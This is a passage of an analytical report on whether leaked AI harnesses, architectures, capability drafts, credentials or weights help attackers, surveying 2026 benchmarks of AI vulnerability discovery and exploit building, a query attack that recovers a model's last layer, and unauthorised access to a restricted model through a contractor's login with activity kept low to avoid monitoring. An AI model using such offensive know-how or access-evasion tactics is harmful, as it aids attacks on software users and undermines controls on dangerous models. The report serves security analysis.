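The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. The WannaCry ransomware used it 28 days later and hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. NotPetya, which used EternalBlue as one of several ways to spread, followed in June and did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, so most victims were people who hadn't installed it.

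These tools already worked when they leaked. A criminal could change a few details and start using them, whereas the person who read the Windows code had to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. That search took only days, but it found only one flaw, in an old browser. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because people remember Mirai and EternalBlue for the great harm they did, while other leaked tools presumably did little.

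A leaked harness like Claude Code's belongs to both groups. Someone who wants to attack its users has to search it for flaws first, but it already works as an agent.

### AI that reads finished programs

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its binary. It used to take an expert, because turning source code into a binary throws away the comments, most of the names and much of the structure. A decompiler can turn the binary back into something like source code, but the result is hard to follow. *VulDec* (2026) notes that automatic flaw detectors designed for source code tend to do worse on this reconstructed code or fail altogether.

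AI models are much better than conventional analysers at finding flaws without source code. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, built an AI agent to look for flaws in closed-source Windows components. It found all 64 vulnerable functions in their test, while the best conventional analyser found at most 35 and raised many false alarms.

Models also improved quickly during 2026. In February, *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński et al., 2026) reported that the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 49% at spotting the backdoors. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) described how Anthropic used its new model on closed-source software. The model rebuilt plausible source code from the binary, then searched that code for flaws while checking its ideas against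 the original binary. It found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that gave full control of smartphones.

Spence and colleagues wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines each, and never published the code, so that models couldn't rely on programs memorized from their training data. They turned these into 262 binaries and set six tasks on each. GPT-5.6 Sol, in its public version and with a limited budget, fully solved 31.5% of the binaries it was graded on. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts. However, Astra ran with its cyber safeguards off and no spending limit, so the gap isn't entirely due to the better model. Astra also had trouble identifying which of its attempts was correct.

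Companies can obfuscate a binary, which means deliberately making it confusing. When Spence and colleagues added their own protections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6. Astra mostly kept its score but cost 1.5 times as much per point, while weaker models cost up to 35 times as much. Quarkslab, a security company, ran its own experiments after a customer declared that AI had made obfuscation obsolete, and concluded that the customer was neither right nor entirely wrong. That seems fair, since obfuscation still works against an attacker with a cheap model but mainly raises costs for one with the best model.

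Finding flaws without source code can be cheap. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave seven models 12 programs from the core of Windows, with no source code and no hints about where to look. GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws at an average of $37 each in model fees. Across all their experiments, the researchers found 146 previously unknown flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. Most of these flaws are far from a usable exploit, though. Only 24 of Sol's 116 were of the kinds that might let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges, and the test required only a crash, not a break-in.

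### Tests with and without the code

None of this shows how much better the models would have done with the source code. Kim and colleagues come close to measuring part of the difference. Microsoft publishes symbols for Windows, which are labels that include function names. GPT-6 Sol found an average of 70 flaws per run with the symbols and 44 without them, or 37% fewer. It found 23 without the main tool for reading binaries.

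The names alone helped Sol find about 1.6 times as many flaws for the same amount of work. That figure is uncertain because the researchers did only one run without symbols, and the plausible range runs from almost no benefit to a little over twice as many flaws. Removing the symbols also reduced the number of flaws found only in programs that handle files and disks. But Spence and colleagues found that removing symbols hurt models' performance a lot in quite different programs too, while the optimisations that trouble human analysts hardly mattered. Models seem to rely heavily on names, and original names are a large part of what a leak like Claude Code's adds to the public file.

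XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, has compared models with and without source code by counting how many known flaws they miss in old versions of web applications. GPT-5 missed 40% and GPT-5.5 missed 10% (Ziegler, 2026, *GPT-5.5*). GPT-5.5 without the source code also did better than GPT-5 with it, so an attacker would have gained more from upgrading the model than from stealing the code. An attacker with both would have done better still, since GPT-5.5 with the code found so many flaws that XBOW considers that version of the test no longer useful.

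In *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026), Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 when neither model had the source code, and 55% fewer when both did. Surprisingly, the better model gained more from the code, at least in relative terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Opus 4.6 misses 20 flaws in 100 without the code and 10 with it. Mythos Preview would then miss 11.6 without it and 4.5 with it. Having the code would cut misses by 61% for Mythos Preview, compared with 50% for Opus 4.6, but keeping it secret would hide only about 7 flaws from Mythos Preview, compared with 10 from Opus 4.6.

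These tests could understate the value of secrecy, because the applications are open source and a model may remember some of the code even when XBOW withholds it. They could also overstate it, because every flaw in them is visible in the code. Many real flaws come from how a company has set up its software or combined it with other programs, and the source code of one program wouldn't reveal those.

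Ziegler also found that taking away access to the running website hurt the models' performance more than taking away the code. This result suits XBOW, whose business is testing running websites, but it is plausible because trying an attack is the easiest way to learn whether it works. An attacker can usually visit the website or install the program without any leak.

### Whoever searches first

Vendors can use AI to search source code for flaws just as thieves can, and they can start earlier. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. They got several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The code had been public that whole time, but apparently nobody had looked in the right way. A company can search its private code in the same way and fix the flaws that are easiest to find before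 anybody steals it.

That works only if the company also fixes what it finds. When Anthropic published its results in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Anderson's model assumes that every flaw disappears as soon as a tester finds it. AI seems to be making that assumption less realistic by finding flaws much faster than people can fix them.

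One search also doesn't find everything. In the Windows tests, GPT-6 Sol found 22 new flaws in the second third of its budget and 43 in the last third, so it was far from running out of flaws to find. In 77 of the 110 findings of previously unknown flaws that Kim and colleagues examined, another model had already inspected the same function by the same point in its budget and never reported a flaw there. A vendor that has checked its code with one model can't assume that an attacker with a different model will find nothing.

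## Does a better agent program make a model better at building exploits?

An AI agent that looks for software flaws is a model inside a harness, and people disagree about which contributes more to its success. This matters for leaks because, if most of the skill is in the model, someone who copies only the harness gains very little.

The evidence so far suggests that the model matters more than the agent program for building exploits. Good agent programs are free and can more than double a middling model's performance at finding flaws, but they help the best models much less.

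### What a harness does during a search

A model can't read a million lines of code at once, so the harness splits the work into pieces it can handle. The harness runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. It also keeps notes on earlier steps, which the model loses once its context fills up. It can check whether a reported flaw is real and start a new attempt when one fails.

DeepSec, a free harness from Vercel Labs, is a typical example. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) describes its three stages. Simple pattern-matching first picks out files that look risky. An agent then investigates those files in batches, and the same model rechecks each finding in a fresh session.

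Anthropic used a simpler setup for Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, quotes the company's description. Anthropic started Claude Code in an isolated container with the target program's source code and, in a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asked it to find a vulnerability.

### What $36 buys

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve an agent with very little money and no outside help. The study used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and an existing harness from New York University. The budget was eight hours on one H100, a chip for running AI models, at a total cost of less than $36.

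Wei and colleagues tested the agent on 36 capture-the-flag exercises from a competition for high school students and set aside another 54 for practice. With 20 rounds of action per attempt, the unimproved agent solved an average of 58% of the exercises on the first attempt. They then tried five ways of using the budget.

| Method | What changes | What the budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attempt | Nothing | Up to 33 attempts |
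| Allow longer attempts | Rounds of action per attempt | On a single attempt, gains stop at 40 rounds, after about 2.5 hours |
| Rewrite the prompt after each failure | The prompt | Up to 15 attempts |
| Fine-tune on the agent's own successes | The weights | One round of training, which takes most of the budget |
| Let the model redesign its own workflow | The harness | About 2 hours per redesign |

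Rewriting the prompt worked best, raising the success rate from 58% to over 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Only the fine-tuning needed access to the weights.

The 40% figure compares up to 15 attempts with a single one, so some of the gain comes from trying more often. But rewriting the prompt still worked better than plain repetition on the same budget. The exercises were easy and the model is old, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to attacks on real software. The redesigned workflows are probably more relevant today. The model improved its own harness, although progress was erratic, and an attacker who can get a model to do that has less need to steal a harness.

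### Same model, different harness

Several studies in 2026 ran the same model in more than one harness. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gaps between harnesses. Its agents had to produce an input that makes a real program follow a particular path deep in its code, which is one of the skills needed to find flaws. The agents could check how close each input came. The table gives the share of about 60 tasks that each model solved.

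| Model | In Claude Code | In its maker's own harness | In Terminus 2, a general harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | Not tested | 10.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 16.7% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | Not tested | 20.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |

Surprisingly, Kimi and Qwen did better in Anthropic's harness than in their own makers' harnesses. Greater tool use doesn't explain the gaps, since Kimi-K2.6 typically used its tools about 240 times per task in Terminus 2 and 68 times in its maker's harness, yet solved fewer tasks in Terminus 2. Each combination of model and harness had only one attempt per task, so the percentages are rough, but a fall from 35% to 4% is unlikely to be due to chance.

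*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic test. The agent got the source code of an open-source program and had to find a flaw and write an input that triggered it, with limits of $10 and 90 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 9.3% of 615 tasks in the free harness OpenHands, and on 18.1% in Claude Code. OpenHands used up its budget faster because it tended to read whole files, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines.

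The better harness therefore helps partly by saving money, and a larger budget alone can improve results as much. On a larger set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 39.7% to 66.3% in the same harness when the researchers removed the $10 limit.

Stronger models seem to need less help. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran four models on a real product whose flaws were not yet public, comparing a bare prompt with a detailed one plus a map of how the program's functions connect. The fuller setup raised the severity-weighted score of the small open-weight model Gemma-4-31B by 86%, GLM-5.1 by 36% and Composer-2.5 by 20%. GPT-5.5 improved by 2%, within the noise. They ran each setup only twice, so the figures are approximate.

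The detailed prompt helped GLM-5.1 even more without the map, raising its confirmed security findings from 30.5 to 71.5 per run. But it also raised the cost of a run from $13 to $71 and the share of false or unresolved reports from 13% to 28%.

One reason weaker models gain more is that a harness can correct their mistakes. In *APT-Agent* (2026), an automated penetration tester succeeded in 59 of 70 attempts, and in 38 after the researchers removed the parts of its harness that repaired faulty commands and cut out repeated actions. Across these tests, the model invented 16 of the 53 commands it sent to Metasploit, a free collection of exploits, and the repair module fixed 10 of them. A model that invents fewer commands benefits less from this module.

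Tests on ordinary programming give similar results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a harness of about 100 lines and 77.6% in the far more elaborate OpenHands. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared a similarly minimal harness with three fuller ones on four models. The fuller harnesses did no better in any of the twelve comparisons and clearly worse in five. No single harness seems to be best for every model, since *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that switching harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same test.

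### Same harness, different model

All of these studies except *APT-Agent* measure finding flaws, triggering them or writing ordinary code. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of the next step, in which the agent starts from an identified flaw and has to turn it into a working attack.

The first, ExploitBench, tests models on 41 patched flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. When all the models ran in the same harness, Mythos Preview took full control of that component for 21 of the flaws, and every other model scored zero. One other model went from zero to 2 when it ran in a proprietary harness, a much smaller gain than the 21 from switching to Mythos Preview.

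The second, ExploitGym, has 898 flaws and a two-hour limit. Both Claude models ran in Claude Code. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only months earlier.

Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran its own models in both tests. But outside academics designed the benchmarks, and those behind ExploitBench verified the results. The differences are also far too large for a modest bias to explain. Someone with Claude Code's source and last winter's best model would have been much less able to build exploits than someone with Mythos Preview.

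### AISLE's test of small models

AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix flaws, reached the opposite conclusion about finding flaws. Days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISLE's founder, Fort, took two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, cut out the relevant code and showed it to eight small or cheap models. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight spotted the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder, and only one model explained it fully. Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model".

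The obvious objection is that AISLE had already done the hardest part of the search by working out which few of an operating system's millions of lines of code to look at. The OpenBSD prompt also told the models which kind of arithmetic to think about.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tried the test without such help in *Needles and haystacks*. It gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the complete file and a plain request to find the vulnerability. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, none found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

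Another critic showed one of Fort's models the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then repeated the test with seven models and published the results. Only one called the fixed code safe every time. A model that reports flaws in almost all code will also flag the code that has real ones, so the eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

AISLE replied that a harness can narrow down the code to examine. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a deliberately simple scanner, a single Python file, that ran cheap models over the entire core of FreeBSD and OpenBSD. It found the FreeBSD flaw without anyone choosing the code in advance. According to clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, this cost less than $100. When clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models, both appeared to miss the flaw on the first run. AISLE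 doesn't seem to have claimed that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw.

A third company, Vidoc Security, got further with better models. Its *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both found the FreeBSD flaw, and that Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD one, for under $30 per file. Vidoc used a free harness called OpenCode, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Semgrep had got nothing from Opus 4.6 on the same flaw, so the setup around the model evidently mattered, unless Vidoc was luckier.

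AISLE's best evidence comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May, Mythos found one real, low-severity flaw in curl, and curl's maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was notably better than earlier AI tools (*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026)). Fort wrote in a comment on the penetration tester's essay that AISLE's full system then found six more flaws in the corrected code. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world. In Firefox, Mythos accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in April, though Mozilla had also built a custom harness for this work.

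AISLE has made a good case that ordinary models in a decent harness can find many of the flaws Mythos can, but not that they can build many of the same exploits. Fort's models only described how an attack might work, and nobody tested their ideas. AISLE says it does not claim to match Mythos at generating exploits.

### Buying the same gain with more attempts

An attacker with a mediocre harness can also just try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

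*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose the old harness succeeds 10% of the time and a better one doubles that.

| Attempts | Old harness (10% each) | Better harness (20% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% |
| 21 | 89% | 99% |

Ten attempts with the better harness achieve about as much as 21 with the old one, a saving of about 11 attempts. If each attempt cost $50, a figure I made up for illustration, that would save $550 per target. A criminal group with a thousand targets would care about this, but a state that wants one valuable exploit would hardly notice.

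But real attempts aren't independent. In the CyberGym-E2E tests, Shi and colleagues found that the great majority of tasks that failed once failed again, because the agent repeated its mistakes. In the extreme case, a 10% success rate means that the agent always succeeds on one target in ten and never on the rest, so 21 attempts at each target would still give 10%.

A harness can help in a way that repetition can't. When the researchers gave Opus 4.5 a summary of its failed attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong, its success rate at finding and fixing a flaw rose from 34.1% to 41.2%. Switching models can also turn up different flaws. Of the 265 security flaws that Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed across 24 combinations of model and harness, 14% turned up with only one model.

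Some targets don't allow retries. Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets an attacker can reset, such as a program on their own computer, and targets they can't, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures. An attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the software, but rarely on a copy of the victim's whole network. Doubling the model's success rate also doesn't help with an exploit it can't build at all, because that rate is zero.

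### The cost of checking

More attempts also produce more false findings, and somebody has to sort through them. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the total cost of this pipeline matters far more than the price of running a model. In a simplified form of their model:

*Cost per real flaw = (cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) ÷ number of real flaws*

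Suppose an agent produces 100 reports at $1 each, and an expert paid $100 an hour spends an hour checking each one. If 72 are real, each real flaw costs $140. If 94 are real, each costs $107. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 achieved close to those shares with DeepSec's detailed prompt. Making the model free would save only about a dollar per flaw, so a harness that filters out false reports is worth much more than one that generates reports cheaply.

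Filters also make mistakes. DeepSec has each model reject its own doubtful findings, but when Galea Curmi and Wilde reviewed 1,232 of these rejections, 680 of the rejected findings were true. Many were duplicates of flaws the model had already reported, but the filter also removed some real flaws that weren't duplicates.

Checking seems to be the main bottleneck for defenders. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic had collected 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects by late May. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed about nine in ten of those. Only 97 fixes had reached the projects.

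Attackers have an easier job than defenders because they don't have to write patches or persuade a maintainer, and one flaw may be enough. They can also check a report by building the exploit and seeing whether it works. Semgrep points out that this method misses real flaws that the model can't exploit, but an attacker has little reason to care about those. The method only works if the model can build exploits, though. An attacker with a weaker model needs a skilled person to check the reports, and a shortage of skilled people already held attackers back before AI.

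### What a leaked harness adds

Attackers can choose from many harnesses without any leak. OpenCode and OpenHands are free general-purpose agents. DeepSec and AISLE's scanner are free tools for finding flaws, and *Cochise* (2026) presents a reference harness for automated penetration testing. Galea Curmi and Wilde print the core of DeepSec's detailed prompt in their paper.

Claude Code itself also belongs in the baseline. The researchers in the tests above ran the ordinary program, so anyone could have doubled the success rate this way before the leak, and the result doesn't show that the source code is valuable. The leak only made it easier to modify the program or move its best parts into another tool.

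Nobody seems to have measured how such changes affect exploit building. If they raised a 10% success rate to 11%, ten attempts with the modified harness would produce about as many successes as eleven with the original. A weak model might gain more, but the programming tests suggest that a strong one would gain little.

A leaked harness from a security company would probably help attackers more than Claude Code. On ExploitBench, the proprietary harness produced two exploits with a model that otherwise produced none, and AISLE's full system found flaws in curl that Mythos had missed. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports a "big gap between raw models and custom harnesses", although Semgrep sells one of those harnesses. Such systems contain years of specialists' decisions about where to look for flaws and which reports to believe. Claude Code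 is a general programming tool, and when Anthropic used it to hunt for flaws, the company supplied a new model and a paragraph of instructions.

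## Does it help to know a model's architecture or its unreleased capabilities?

Knowing a model's architecture, or that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking, does little to help an attacker build exploits, because neither gives the attacker anything to run. A leaked harness, by contrast, runs once somebody connects a model to it. But even a minor detail can matter a great deal if it helps outsiders reach the model itself. In April 2026 a small group got into Claude Mythos Preview partly because they knew how Anthropic names its web addresses.

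### What a design leaves to pay for

A network with the right architecture but no training produces gibberish. Anyone who obtains only the architecture still has to collect the training data, pay for the computing and employ people who know how to train a large model.

The computing bill is the easiest to estimate. A common rule of thumb is:

*Arithmetic operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens of training text*

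Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that is 25 million chip-hours, or about 15 weeks on 10,000 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, training would cost $50 million if the run works the first time. With a secret design trick that made training 20% cheaper, it would still cost $40 million. Few attackers have that much money, and those who do can download a trained model for free instead.

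The large developers spend far more than this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. That figure covers the whole company, not one model, but it gives some idea of the computing power that someone who stole only a model's architecture would lack.

A model's architecture also doesn't include the training that makes the model good at security work. OpenAI said in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Someone who knew only how that model's layers connect would learn nothing about that training.

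A leaked design also reveals less and less that isn't already public. Anyone who releases a model's weights has to release its architecture too, because otherwise nobody could run the model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the full design of a model with 671 billion weights in December 2024. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, followed in July 2025 with Kimi K2, which has about a trillion. A leak from a closed developer would add only what that developer does differently. A rival AI company might pay well for that information, but it seems of little use to a hacker.

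### The theft of one layer in 2024

Developers of closed models still keep their designs secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it didn't disclose even the model's size, citing competition and safety. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that a paying customer could work out some of these details by sending a model enough queries.

Their attack relies on how a language model chooses its next token. The model first boils the prompt down to a list of numbers. Its last layer, a large grid of weights, then turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

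*scores = last layer × list of numbers*

A model's width is the length of the list of numbers from which its last layer computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its 32,000 scores depend on only 8,192 numbers. In a toy model with a width of two, the scores for any third prompt are a weighted sum of the scores for the first two, however large the vocabulary. In general, the width is the number of prompts after which new scores add no information. An attacker can also use these scores to recover the last layer, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns that nobody can undo from the outputs alone.

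Commercial services didn't show customers all the scores, but some showed the top few and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers combined these two features to recover the other scores. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
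| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. In the same month, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated one of those two, the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, at about 4,096, for under $1,000.

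Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing. OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. One simple measure the researchers suggested was to stop customers from using the two features together, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

None of this gave anyone any hacking ability. The last layer only converts the result of a model's computation into token scores, and in LLaMA 65B it holds about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. A model's ability to find flaws in programs is mostly in the earlier layers, and the researchers saw no obvious way to recover even one of those. They concluded that learning the last layer had "no immediate practical consequences". In 2024, someone who wanted help with an exploit would have gotten more of it by spending the $200 on using the model.

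The attack could conceivably help indirectly. The researchers thought a recovered layer might improve other attacks on the same model, but they left that for future work. Finlayson and colleagues showed that these patterns in the scores also identify which model produced an output and reveal some kinds of update. An attacker could use this to learn which model runs inside a company's product, although many companies announce it.

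### The leaked Mythos draft

Knowing what a model can do is potentially more useful to an attacker than knowing its design, because the attacker might learn what is worth trying. One test case is Anthropic's exposure of close to 3,000 unpublished files, which Nolan reported on 26 March 2026. Anyone could search and download the files because the company's blog software made uploads public unless somebody changed a setting. Many of the files were leftover images and banners.

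One file was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. It called the model larger and more expensive than Anthropic's existing ones and "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It also predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could fix them, and said Anthropic would therefore give defenders access first. Anthropic closed the file store the day Fortune told it about the problem, blamed human error, and confirmed that it was testing a model it considered a "step change". Nolan's sources saw the unreleased features in the Claude Code leak five days later as further signs that a launch was near.

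Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and published far more about its abilities than the draft contained. The draft could therefore have given an attacker a head start of at most 12 days.

### What an attacker could do with the news

An attacker might invest more in AI-assisted hacking after learning that it works. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and would bring in $500,000 if it succeeded. An attacker who gives it a 10% chance expects to lose $50,000 and doesn't start. If news of a better model raises that estimate to 40%, the attacker expects to make a profit of $100,000, even though only their beliefs have changed.

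After researchers published the first attacks on banks' cash machine processors, many more followed. This is some evidence that knowing an attack is possible helps people find others. But the publications also explained how the attacks worked, so they don't show what effect the news of success alone would have had.

The draft also described a model that the attacker didn't have. It should have raised the estimate much less for someone stuck with an ordinary model, which would still fail at exploits only Mythos could build. There was also plenty of public evidence already. Opus 4.6 had found previously unknown flaws in real software in February, and Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. A hacker who followed the news would not have needed more persuading by late March. It is conjecture that anyone changed plans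 because of the draft, although outsiders would find such a case nearly impossible to recognise.

The news might also encourage attackers to work harder to elicit capabilities from the models they already have. There is better evidence that people respond this way. After the April announcement, security companies such as AISLE and Vidoc tried to reproduce Mythos's findings with public models, with some success. But they were working from specific flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Knowing that a particular operating system contains a flaw greatly narrows the search. As far as Nolan's report shows, the draft revealed only that a model was good at finding flaws, which doesn't narrow the search at all.

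The remaining possibility is that the attacker tries to get access to the model, as one group did on the day of the announcement.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general sale. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a dozen launch partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software first.

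On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people had been using the model since 7 April. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members collected information about unreleased AI models. The story came from one anonymous source, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration.

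The group needed credentials and the model's online address to get in. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) explains that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. The group guessed the address from the formats Anthropic had used to name its earlier models online. A recent data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI, had exposed those formats. According to Tom's Hardware, the hackers who broke into Mercor got in through LiteLLM, a free third-party tool.

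The address was probably useless without the credentials, and the reverse may also have been true. It isn't clear whether the contractor was meant to have access to Mythos. Jeff Brown, a security adviser quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), described the incident as a basic supply-chain problem that only looked like an AI problem.

The group apparently did nothing harmful. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group built simple websites, and the source told Bloomberg that it had not used the model for cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE reports that the group reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. If so, monitoring limited what the group did even though it hadn't caught anyone. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic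 models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. But the group didn't need to break into Anthropic's servers to use the model. The statement's wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the problem from Bloomberg. The group reportedly still had access at that point, two weeks after it got in.

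Two weeks would have been more than enough time for a real attacker to get working exploits. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning. An attacker with the group's access could have done the same, unless the safeguards on the contractor's account prevented it.

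### Whether others got in too

Some commentators concluded that foreign governments must already have had the model. David Lindner, Contrast Security's security chief, said that if a random Discord forum got access, "it's already been breached by China" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The technology blog Daring Fireball asked why anyone should assume that the intelligence agencies of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran didn't have it too.

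Neither offered evidence, and the Discord group had an insider, which a foreign agency might or might not have had. But Lindner's other argument is stronger. The Glasswing organisations probably let thousands of employees use the model between them, and any one of those people could have leaked access. If 3,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be:

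*1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%*

With 50 people, the chance would be only 5%. The 1 in 1,000 is a guess, but the calculation shows why it is so hard to keep a model restricted while sharing it with more than 50 organisations. The calculation doesn't account for who gets in. A spy agency would presumably try harder than a group of hobbyists, and would keep its access secret rather than show screenshots to Bloomberg.

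Publicity may have made matters worse. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was "effectively a challenge" to get in. That is plausible, but this group was looking for unreleased models anyway. There is no report that it used the March draft, which at most would have led it to start looking earlier.

### Why an address mattered more than a design

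Anthropic's naming habits mattered because they helped lead to a working model, even though they are less interesting than GPT-3.5's architecture. The damage such a detail can do also depends on whether the developer can change it after exposure.

| Exposed detail | Does it lead to a usable model? | Can the developer change it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Width of gpt-3.5-turbo | No | Only by altering or replacing the model |
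| Draft announcement of Mythos | No | No |
| Naming pattern for addresses | Yes, with a working login | Yes |
| Contractor's login | Yes, with the address | Yes |
| Weights | Yes, with enough hardware | No |

A developer can fake some details of a model's architecture. Carlini and colleagues showed that adding dummy weights to the last layer made GPT-2 Small, an old model with a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

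A developer benefits from being able to change an exposed detail only if it knows about the exposure and acts on it. The Mercor breach was public before the launch, so Anthropic could have chosen an address that didn't follow the old pattern. A better fix would have been to limit each login to the models its owner has permission to use. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a model should stay out of reach even when everybody knows its address.

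Cutting off a login also doesn't remove any exploits that somebody has already built with it. But it quickly ends their access to the model, which no order could do to someone with a copy of the weights. In June 2026 a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access while Cisco and some other early testers kept theirs, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

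## What can an attacker do with the weights?

Weights are the only exposed internal that lets an attacker with enough hardware run a frontier model unmonitored, keep it permanently and train it further. Most of their value for building exploits comes from what the model can already do, because extra training on hacking would probably improve it little.

No theft of a frontier developer's weights had become public by early December 2026. An organised criminal group could afford to run a stolen model, which would probably cost between $20,000 and $260,000 a month, but stealing the model would be harder.

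### What changes once somebody has a copy

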